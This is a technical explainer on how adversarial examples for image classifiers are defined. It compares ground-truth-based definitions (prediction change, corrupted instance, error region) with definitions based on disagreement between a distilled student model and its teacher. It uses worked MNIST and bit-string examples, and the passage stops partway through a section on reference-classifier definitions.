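# Definitions of adversarial examples: misclassified inputs and inputs on which a student and teacher model disagree

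## Classifiers, small perturbations and distillation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. The standard case is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an image classifier puts in the wrong class. Researchers use two standards for what counts as wrong. Most compare the model's answer with the correct class of the image (the ground truth). A smaller group, who work on compact models that imitate larger ones, compare the compact model's answer with the larger model's. The same altered photograph can count as a failure under one comparison and not under the other, so a claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies which comparison was used.

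### How a classifier reaches an answer

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image in the form of a list of pixel values, and picks one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, known as a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

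Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $q_i$ is the model's confidence in that class. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits into only three classes, and its logits for an image are 4 for "3", 2 for "8" and 1 for "5". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the confidences are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is the class with the highest confidence, here "3". Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

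The confidence that a network computes for an answer need not match how often the network is right, and a network can assign 97% confidence to a wrong answer. Two networks can also give the same answer with very different confidences, which matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide when a human should take over.

### Distance between inputs

To make "altered slightly" precise, researchers choose a way of measuring the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$. Two measures cover most of the literature. The maximum-change norm, written $\|x'-x\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, $\|x'-x\|_2$, is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel value, add the squares and take the root. Once the norm is fixed, the perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the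 original:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

(With the maximum-change norm this "ball" is really a cube, but the name has stuck.)

Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. One step is then 1/255. A common limit in image experiments is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031) in the maximum-change norm, which lets every pixel value move up to eight steps in either direction. Most such changes are hard for a person to notice. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. For a mid-grey image of that size, each pixel has 17 permitted values, so the ball around the image contains $17^{784}$ images, more than $10^{964}$, which is too many to check one at a time.

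The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Moving all 784 pixels by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.88, while turning one pixel from black to mid-grey gives a distance of about 0.5. But the single-pixel change is about sixteen times larger when measured by the maximum change to any pixel.

Researchers use a ball mostly to save labelling effort, even though an attacker could send any image. Nobody has labelled the altered images, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that the ball is an easy way to copy a known label to nearby unlabelled points. On this view $\varepsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, and it is a misconception that the perturbation has to be invisible. Goodfellow supports the maximum-change norm by comparing MNIST digits. The closest pair of different digits by Euclidean distance, a 4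 and a 9, were 2.83 apart, yet random noise that left a 4 recognisable moved it 4.8. A Euclidean ball wide enough to include the noise would therefore also include images of another digit. In the maximum-change norm, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart, so a ball can include the noise and still exclude the other digits. Goodfellow also describes the set-up as a toy game for basic research and not a model of real attacks.

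### Where the term came from

The term dates from December 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ and looked for the change $r$ of smallest Euclidean length that would make the network $f$ give some other chosen answer $l$, while keeping all $m$ pixel values in their legal range:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

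Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and image they tested, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original but that the network misclassified. In one demonstration, the network classified all the altered images as "ostrich", whatever the originals showed.

Random noise is far less effective than tailored changes. On MNIST, models still correctly classified 51% of digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none under tailored changes with less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Szegedy and colleagues also tested each model's adversarial examples on other models. Among six models trained on MNIST, between 2% and 87% of one model's examples also fooled another. Security researchers tend to stress the high end of that range because it means an attacker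 can build an attack on one model and use it on another. The low end matters just as much here because when an altered image fools only one of two models, they disagree about it, even though they learned the same task from the same data.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with a one-step formula and adopted the maximum-change norm. On MNIST they used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a generous limit that they justified by noting that the digits are nearly pure black and white. At this setting, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

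They explained the weakness with simple arithmetic. Suppose the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that shrinks the gap, reduces it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the gap shrinks by about 2.5 (ignoring pixels already at black or white, which can move only one way). In the digit example above, "3" led "8" by 2, so this would change the answer. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the arithmetic to apply.

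Goodfellow, who recalls coining the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, said in 2018 that the field had no standard definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs that the model misclassifies and, within a few paragraphs, as inputs that alter its predictions. An input can fit one description and not the other if the model was already wrong about the original image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject in terms of a small change and an incorrect output.

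### Distillation

The comparison between two models comes from a different line of work, which aimed to reduce the computation needed to run networks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that training can use a huge amount of computation and doesn't need to run in real time, while a deployed model has to answer many users quickly. They proposed training a large model, or a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and then training a small model to reproduce the resulting predictions. The large model is now usually called the teacher, the small one the student, and the procedure distillation.

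What the student learns from is the teacher's full set of confidences, including those for the wrong classes. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times likelier than taking the car for a carrot. A plain label ("BMW") carries none of this. The trouble is that a good teacher's confidences in wrong classes may be as low as one in a million, too small to have much effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided all the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

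$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary softmax. At $T = 4$ the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the digit example give confidences of 0.481, 0.292 and 0.227 in place of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The order is the same, but the softened confidences give the student a clear signal that this "3" looks more like an "8" than a "5". Hinton and colleagues call such confidences soft targets. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) uses another common name, soft labels, in contrast to hard class labels.

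Training then minimises a weighted average of two terms. Write $p$ for the teacher's confidences and $q$ for the student's, both at temperature $T$, write $q^{(1)}$ for the student's confidences at temperature 1, and let $y$ be the hard label, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,H(p, q) + \alpha\, H(y, q^{(1)}), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

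$H$ is the cross-entropy, which penalises the student for low confidence where the target probability is high. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the first term by about $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. The basic loss already compares the student with both the teacher, in the first term, and the ground truth, in the second. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the label term. They kept it because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer.

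Many later methods write the first term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of confidences lies from another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so with a fixed teacher, minimising either trains the same student. It is zero when the two sets of confidences are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if a teacher assigns confidences (0.9, 0.1) to two classes and a student assigns (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$. Swapping the teacher and student gives 0.311, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the usual sense.

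The divergence also does not show whether the two models choose the same class. In the example just given, they do. If the teacher instead has (0.51, 0.49) and the student (0.49, 0.51), they choose different classes, yet the divergence is only 0.0008, nearly three hundred times smaller than in that example. A student with a very low training loss can therefore still disagree with its teacher on inputs where the teacher is close to undecided.

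Distillation works well as measured by test errors. On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another experiment, they removed every "3" from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It could do this because the teacher's confidences on other digits carried information about what a three looks like.

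Error counts only loosely limit how often a teacher and student disagree. A teacher with 67 errors and a student with 74 must give different answers on at least 7 test images, and they differ on 141 if their errors fall on entirely different images. Any number in between is possible, and the counts give no information about altered images.

### A tested model and its copy

The reasons for shrinking models have not changed much since 2015. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives self-driving cars and small medical devices as places where a large network may not fit. For language models, the motive is often price. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Engineers also compress networks directly. Pruning removes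 weights or whole units that contribute little, and quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits. Neither needs a separate student network, but both produce a smaller model that is supposed to behave like the original, so it is natural to compare the two.

Under the misclassification definition, an adversarial example is a slightly perturbed input to which the model assigns the wrong class. Lamb and colleagues introduced the disagreement definition, under which an adversarial disagreement example is an input to which the student and teacher assign the same class, although they assign different classes to some other input in its perturbation ball.

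Lamb and colleagues illustrate their definition with an MNIST "3" that a teacher and its distilled student both classify correctly with high confidence. After a change of at most 0.1 per pixel, the teacher still answers "3" but the student answers "8". The changed image is an adversarial example for the student under both definitions. If the teacher had answered "8" and the student "3", the image would qualify only under the disagreement definition, because the student would be correct. If both had answered "8", it would qualify only under the misclassification definition, because the two models would agree.

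When a company thoroughly tests a large model (the teacher) but deploys a small copy (the student), whether it needs to compare the two depends on whether it can test the student directly. If the task is reading digits and the company has plenty of labelled images, it can measure the student's accuracy without reference to the teacher. Often, though, it cannot repeat every test, because the original tests may have taken months of expert time or covered questions for which nobody has a list of correct answers. The test results for the teacher then apply to the student only as far as the two behave alike. A student that closely matches the teacher will also share any flaws the tests missed.

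The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to reduce risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for a model that meets the criteria for being "similarly safe or safer". A company could try to show that a distilled model qualifies with evidence that it scores similarly to the original model on the same tests, or that the two models give the same answer to each input.

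## Choosing labels as the standard: three definitions of misclassification

To score a model on an altered image, someone has to decide what the right answer is. There are three candidates: the model's own answer on the original image, the true class of the original image, and the true class of the altered image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three in the literature and gave each a name. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer on an input $x$, and $c(x)$ for the true class of $x$. An altered input $x'$ in the perturbation ball around $x$ is adversarial if

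- $f(x') \neq f(x)$, under the prediction-change definition;
- $f(x') \neq c(x)$, under the corrupted-instance definition;
- $f(x') \neq c(x')$, under the error-region definition.

"Corrupted instance" refers to the model's task of recovering the original input's class from a damaged copy. The "error region" is the set of all inputs the model gets wrong, and an attacker succeeds by pushing an input into it.

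Each definition yields two measurements. The risk at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that have at least one adversarial input in their ball. For the error-region definition this is

$$\text{Risk}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_x\left[\,\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x') \neq c(x')\,\right]$$

and the other two risks differ only in the final comparison. The robustness is the average distance from an input to the nearest adversarial one. At radius zero the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change risk is zero for every model, good or bad.

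The table shows how the definitions treat five alterations of a handwritten "3". The last two are large enough to turn the digit into a real "5".

| What happens | True class, before → after | Model's answer, before → after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary attack succeeds | 3 → 3 | 3 → 8 | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial |
| An old mistake persists | 3 → 3 | 8 → 8 | no | adversarial | adversarial |
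| The alteration repairs a mistake | 3 → 3 | 8 → 3 | adversarial | no | no |
| The model follows a real change | 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | adversarial | adversarial | no |
| The model misses a real change | 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | no | no | adversarial |

All three definitions coincide when the model classifies the original input correctly and the true class is constant throughout the ball. The first condition means that $f(x) = c(x)$, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions make the same comparison. The second means that $c(x') = c(x)$, so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions also make the same comparison. The first condition is easy to check on a labelled test set. If a model is 98% accurate, its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks differ by at most 2 percentage points, because the two definitions can differ only on inputs whose originals the model got wrong.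 The second condition is usually an assumption. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, regard it as natural for image classification, where the altered picture still looks like the original.

The definitions also need different data. Prediction change needs no labels. The corrupted-instance definition needs one label per original input, which a test set provides. The error-region definition needs the true class of every altered input, which nobody has. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, chose the corrupted-instance definition for that reason. They also rejected prediction change for measuring a whole network, because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would get a perfect score. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) instead treats robustness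 and accuracy as separate properties and holds that a measure of one should not include the other. On that view, such a network is robust but inaccurate. Either position is workable if prediction-change figures are always reported with the model's accuracy.

(Even with every label, the ball is too large to search in full, so researchers estimate each risk by attack or bound it by proof.)

### One model, fifty bits or ten

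Diochnos and colleagues built an example, simple enough to work through by hand, in which the definitions give very different results. Each input is a string of 100 bits, all strings are equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ. The true class is 1 if certain bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. This kind of rule is called a monotone conjunction. Suppose the rule depends on 20 of the 100 bits. The learner is given 7,232 labelled strings, but not which 20 bits the rule uses.

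The learner is the textbook algorithm Find-S. It starts with the strictest possible rule, that all 100 bits must be 1. For each class 1 string in the sample, it drops from the rule every position where that string has a 0. A random string belongs to class 1 with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, so the sample almost certainly contains none and the algorithm keeps the 100-bit rule. That rule wrongly requires 80 of the bits to be 1, yet it errs on only about one string in a million, because it nearly always outputs 0 and the true class is nearly always 0.

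To change this model's answer from 0 to 1, an attacker has to turn every 0 in the string into a 1, and a random string has about 50 of them. More exactly, the prediction-change robustness of a rule with $k$ bits is

$$\frac{k}{2} + 2^{-k}$$

which is 50 for $k = 100$. The corrupted-instance robustness is about 50 too, because the model is right about nearly every original. Under the error-region definition the attacker needs far less. Setting the 20 relevant bits to 1 makes the true class 1 while the model goes on answering 0, and about half of those bits are 1 already, so about 10 flips are enough. The whole gap between 50 and 10 comes from the last row of the table, where the model misses a real change.

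The gap between the measures depends on the learner. Diochnos and colleagues also ran an algorithm that limits its rule to eight bits, and for true rules of 20 bits or more the three measures were nearly equal, at about 4 flips by the formula above. A comparison of the two learners therefore depends heavily on the definition. The Find-S model is about twelve times as robust as the other learner's under prediction change, and about two and a half times as robust under error region.

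The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. When the true rule has eight bits or fewer, Find-S recovers it exactly, so no string can fool the model under the error-region definition and its robustness is infinite. But flipping about four bits, on average, still changes the output of an eight-bit rule, so the other two definitions assign low robustness to a model that is never wrong. This is why Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default and treat the others as approximations for when the true class of $x'$ is unknown.

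They used that definition to prove a limit on the robustness of every classifier of uniformly random bit strings. If the classifier errs on 1% of strings of length $n$, an attacker who may change about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise the error to 50%. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is 117 bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to a broad class of input distributions in which most points lie close to any set of substantial size. Neither result covers photographs, whose distribution has no known formula.

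### What each definition lets a model learn

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied the corrupted-instance definition, which they called "constant in the ball", and the error-region definition, which they called "exact in the ball". They asked whether a learner could reach low risk from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the input length.

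Constancy can be the wrong requirement. In parity, for example, the true class is 1 if the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class, so the true function itself has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 at a radius of a single bit. On uniformly random strings, a model that ignores its input and always outputs 0 does better, with a risk of one half. Parity is an extreme case, but for any task, zero risk is possible only if the balls around inputs of one class never meet the balls around inputs of another. As the radius grows, the definition eventually requires a single label for the whole space.

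Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the true function always has zero risk, but it can be hard to find because the learner must also be right about inputs that never appear in its data. Suppose the true class is either the first bit or the second bit of a string, and the two bits are equal in every string the data source produces. No amount of data can show which bit is the true class. In ordinary learning theory this does not matter, since both candidates give the right label on every string from the source. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits creates a string on which the candidates disagree, so any label a model gives it is wrong under one of them. Averaged over the two candidates, the model's risk is at least one half.

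Gourdeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the learner must work for every distribution, it can efficiently learn only trivial families of functions (at most two functions, which differ on every input), even if the attacker can flip only one bit. But for monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings, a learner can succeed if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than $\log n$. If it grows faster, no polynomial number of examples is enough. This is because, as in the Find-S example, two long rules with no bits in common both give class 0 to every string in the sample, so the learner cannot tell them apart, but the attacker can reach strings where they differ.

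A learner that can ask for the true class of any string it chooses can recover a monotone conjunction exactly with one question per bit. For each bit, it sets that bit to 0 in the all-ones string and checks whether the class changes. Having someone available to label chosen inputs therefore makes exact learning possible for some problems, which it rarely is with only a fixed data set.

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also adopts, but they concede that requiring a model to be correct in an entire ball may be too strict. Their work is about bit strings and simple rules, and it does not show that image classifiers face the same thresholds. The warning about constancy still applies to image classifiers because it does not depend on the learner. If the true class changes inside the ball, the corrupted-instance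 definition penalises the correct model.

### When people change their answer and the model does not

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens with real classifiers. They separate two kinds of failure, both starting from an image that the model classifies correctly. In a sensitivity adversarial example, a change within the radius alters the model's answer, on the assumption that the true class stays the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the change alters the true class and the model's answer stays the same:

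$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad c(x') \neq c(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

They add that $x'$ must still belong to some class, so scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it does not count. One of their examples turns a "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels.

To find such images automatically, they took a handwritten digit from MNIST, searched for the nearest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like that digit, within the limit. They made 100 images this way for each kind of limit, and one author made 50 more by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

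With changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the automated images and 26% of the hand-made ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. When the limit was on the number of pixels changed rather than the size of each change, 55% of the automated images succeeded, with an average of about 26 altered pixels. The labellers assigned every untouched digit to its original class.

Models trained to resist attack did worse on these images than an undefended model. When changes of size 0.3 had led people to assign an image to a new class, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and a network trained against changes of that size never did. At 0.4, the undefended network agreed 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a defended model with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that size, agreed 8% of the time.

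One model has a certificate, a mathematical proof that on 87% of test digits its answer is correct and stays the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated images at 0.4, this model's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but changes of this size often alter the label people give, and the model is then wrong to keep its original answer.

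A model this insensitive can still score 99% on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so in-between images never appear in the test set. A model can also rely on clues that work only within MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which should be a poor way to tell whether a digit is an "8" but predicts it fairly well in MNIST. Changes of 0.4 per pixel do not destroy this clue. Random rotations and shifts during training made models agree with people more often, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

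The samples are small, and MNIST is an easy data set that Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. The results are still enough to show that a corrupted-instance score and an error-region score can move in opposite directions, and that training a model to improve the first can worsen the second.

### Comparing confidences at the altered point

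Even when the true class is constant in the ball, the chance that a picture belongs to that class need not be. Some pictures are more ambiguous than others. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual training objective goes wrong at this point. Write $\pi(x)$ for the true probabilities of the classes given an input $x$, and $q(x)$ for the model's confidences. The usual objective compares the model at the altered point with the data at the original point:

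$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(\pi(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)\right]$$

Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares both at the altered point:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(\pi(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)\right]$$

In both formulas $D$ is the KL divergence. These are the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions again, with probabilities in place of classes.

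Suppose a picture is a "3" with probability 0.9, and a slightly blurred version is a "3" with probability 0.7. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities is as good as possible. The usual objective still gives it a penalty of $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.3) \approx 0.116$ for being less confident about the blurred picture, while the penalty under SCORE is zero. The most probable class is "3" for both pictures, so a test that compares only classes counts no error. Pang and colleagues conclude that the training objective needs to change, but that the usual measure of robust accuracy can stay as it is, provided the true class is constant in the ball.

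The choice of definition bears on a long dispute over whether robustness conflicts with accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a model has to give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust. Diochnos and colleagues point out that the proof uses a corrupted-instance definition. Pang and colleagues suggest that the definition may cause the conflict, since a model that outputs the true probabilities is not optimal under the usual objective.

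Nobody can minimise SCORE directly, because nobody knows $\pi(x')$. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance, one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. They then prove that

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within a ball. Lowering the usual objective therefore helps at first. Once it falls below $C$, the left-hand side starts to grow, and further training makes the model smoother than the data. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE began to rise at about that point while the usual objective kept falling.

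The experiments support the idea less directly than the theory does. True distances worked poorly in training, so Pang and colleagues used squared error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they started from a strong existing training method with a radius of 8/255. Changing the loss raised accuracy on unaltered images from 85.97% to 88.61%, and robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 60.73% to 61.04%. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a larger network, ordinary accuracy rose from 60.46% to 65.56%, while robust accuracy fell from 33.49% to 33.05%. But squared error still compares the model's output at the altered point with the label of the original, so the experiments show that a different loss reduces the trade-off, but not how much of the trade-off the definition itself caused.

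### Adversarial examples without a ball

All the definitions so far start from an original input and limit how far the attacker may move from it. In 2018, Goodfellow argued for dropping both requirements and defining an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make the model err. Goodfellow's example is an unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". It qualifies because Goodfellow deliberately looked for a strange setting that would confuse the model.

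The broad definition compares a model's behaviour with correct behaviour, and human perception is only a way of estimating what is correct. People misread optical illusions, and a model could in principle be harder to fool than a person. The definition keeps the error-region comparison, $f(x') \neq c(x')$, but drops the requirement that $x'$ lie in a ball around the original input. Goodfellow also defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intent, so an attempt that fails still counts. One reason is that if only successful attempts counted, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples.

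The broad definition is closer to what real attackers do and describes well what to worry about, but robustness under it is hard to measure. Without a ball around a labelled input, there is no existing label to reuse, and two teams who look for strange photographs will find different ones. This makes the definition a poor basis for ranking models.

### Definitions in current use

Recent papers use different definitions. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives formulas for all three in a section titled "Definition zoo", and warns that researchers who confuse them can make claims that only seem to contradict each other. Liu works with the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions because the true class of a perturbed input is usually unavailable.

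*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the model be wrong about the altered input and that the alteration leave the true class unchanged. In the table of five cases, only the ordinary attack and the persistent mistake would qualify. But the paper counts failures using standard robust accuracy, which compares the model's answer with the class of the original input, and it says that this measures stability rather than correctness.

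In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) count an input as an adversarial example only if the model classifies the original correctly and gives a different answer for that input, which must lie in the ball around the original. A mistake that the model makes on the original and repeats throughout the ball is therefore not an adversarial example. They question their own definition by asking whether an original that the model gets wrong should count as adversarial relative to a neighbour that it gets right. They also list six ways of measuring robustness and report that researchers have not agreed on any of them.

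Papers today mostly use the corrupted-instance definition to count adversarial examples, even though they often describe them in error-region terms. To compare two results, a reader has to check the formula for each score, because the introduction may describe a different definition.

### Choosing a radius

Everything that separates the corrupted-instance definition from the error-region definition depends on whether the true class changes inside the ball, and so on the radius. For a given input, the largest safe radius lies just below the size of the smallest change that produces a different class:

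$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|x' - x\| : x' \text{ belongs to a class other than } c(x)\}$$

Nobody can compute this for photographs, but labelled data give an upper limit. If two images of different classes are a distance $d$ apart, the image halfway between them is $d/2$ from each. Balls of radius $d/2$ or more around the two images both contain this midpoint, so no model can classify both images correctly and also give a single label throughout each ball. Goodfellow's closest pair of different MNIST digits is 0.76 apart, so a radius of 0.4 is too large.

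Changes smaller than the limit can still alter the label people give an image. At 0.3 the balls around that pair do not overlap, yet people changed their answer on more than a fifth of the altered digits in the study by Tramèr and colleagues. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in real image data sets are separated, and concluded that a model can in principle be both robust and accurate on them. That conclusion applies to the images in the data sets, but may not hold for the images in between, which are the ones an attacker makes.

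For colour photographs, the usual limit of 8/255 looks cautious by comparison. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, changes of 25/255 that reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 that could shift an image from one class towards another. Some researchers had nonetheless aimed for robustness at 32/255. The Euclidean norm is riskier when the object is small. In one photograph, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

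A radius that is too small leaves the model fragile just outside the ball. An MNIST network trained at 0.3 has very little resistance at 0.4, even to changes that any person would ignore. A radius that is too large is harder to notice, because the usual score keeps improving. Researchers can catch this by having people relabel altered images from near the edge of the ball, including some that a person made by hand to change the class, and comparing the model with both the old and new labels. The certified MNIST model's 96% against 63% is an example of the problem. If an undefended model agrees with people more often than the robust one does, the training has gone too far. Perhaps no radius avoids this completely. In the MNIST experiments, even models trained at radii below 0.1 missed more real changes of class than the undefended model did.

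A more serious problem is that the same size limit applies to every image and every direction of change. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways, each measuring 240/255 in the maximum-change norm. Noise, blur and a shift in colour saturation leave it a rose hip, but the fourth change turns it into something else. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this problem has no easy fix. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification task, since one could label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

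Muthukumar and colleagues propose a partial solution that measures how far a change moves an image towards another class. For each direction that eventually leads out of the image's true class, they divide the component of the change in that direction by the distance to the class boundary. The threat is the largest of these ratios. If it is below 1, the true class cannot have changed, however large the change is in the ordinary norm. Computing the threat exactly requires knowing where the boundaries are, so in practice they estimate the directions that leave the class from training images of other classes. The estimate can distinguish blur from a change of object better than a fixed radius can, but its accuracy is limited by the labelled images near the one being changed.

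## Choosing a teacher as the standard: disagreement between models

Nobody has recorded the true class of every altered image, but a second classifier can label any input. This reference classifier may be a group of people, a program or a larger network. Let $t(x)$ be the class it assigns to $x$, and let $f(x)$ remain the class assigned by the model under test. Since 2016, researchers have proposed several definitions that use a reference classifier. These definitions differ on whether the two classifiers must agree on the original input, whether the reference's label may change after the alteration, and whether and how to limit the alteration.

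### Adding a second classifier

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, objected that the usual formula asks for a small change and a new answer from the model, but leaves out the observer who is supposed not to notice the change. They added an oracle, meaning whatever process generates the correct labels for the task, and assumed that it makes no errors. An altered input $x'$ is then adversarial if

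$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad t(x') = t(x), \qquad d_t(x, x') < \delta$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between two inputs in the features that the oracle uses. People reading a handwritten "0" ignore the background pixels, so changing the background adds nothing to this distance. For malicious PDF files, the oracle can instead be a virtual machine that opens each file and checks what the file does, while the learned classifier is a faster substitute.

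Wang and colleagues describe the original input as correctly classified, but their formula does not require this. An alteration that corrects a misclassification can therefore count as adversarial, as it does under the prediction-change definition.

They call a model strong-robust if it almost always gives the same answer to two inputs that the oracle puts in the same class and that lie close together in the oracle's features. A model that gives every input the same answer therefore qualifies. One unnecessary feature is enough to destroy this property, however accurate the model is. Suppose the oracle looks only at $x_1$, and the model answers "positive" when $x_1 + 0.01x_2 > 0$. The model is right at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, but moving $x_2$ to −101 changes its answer, even though the distance $d_t$ between the two inputs is zero. However, the proof allows features to take any real value.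 If $x_2$ has to stay between −1 and 1, changing it can change the model's answer only where $x_1$ is within 0.01 of zero, so in practice it matters how heavily a model relies on the extra feature.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, went back to an ordinary perturbation ball and required the two classifiers to agree at the start. For them, $x'$ is adversarial if

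$$f(x) = t(x), \qquad t(x') = t(x), \qquad f(x') \neq t(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

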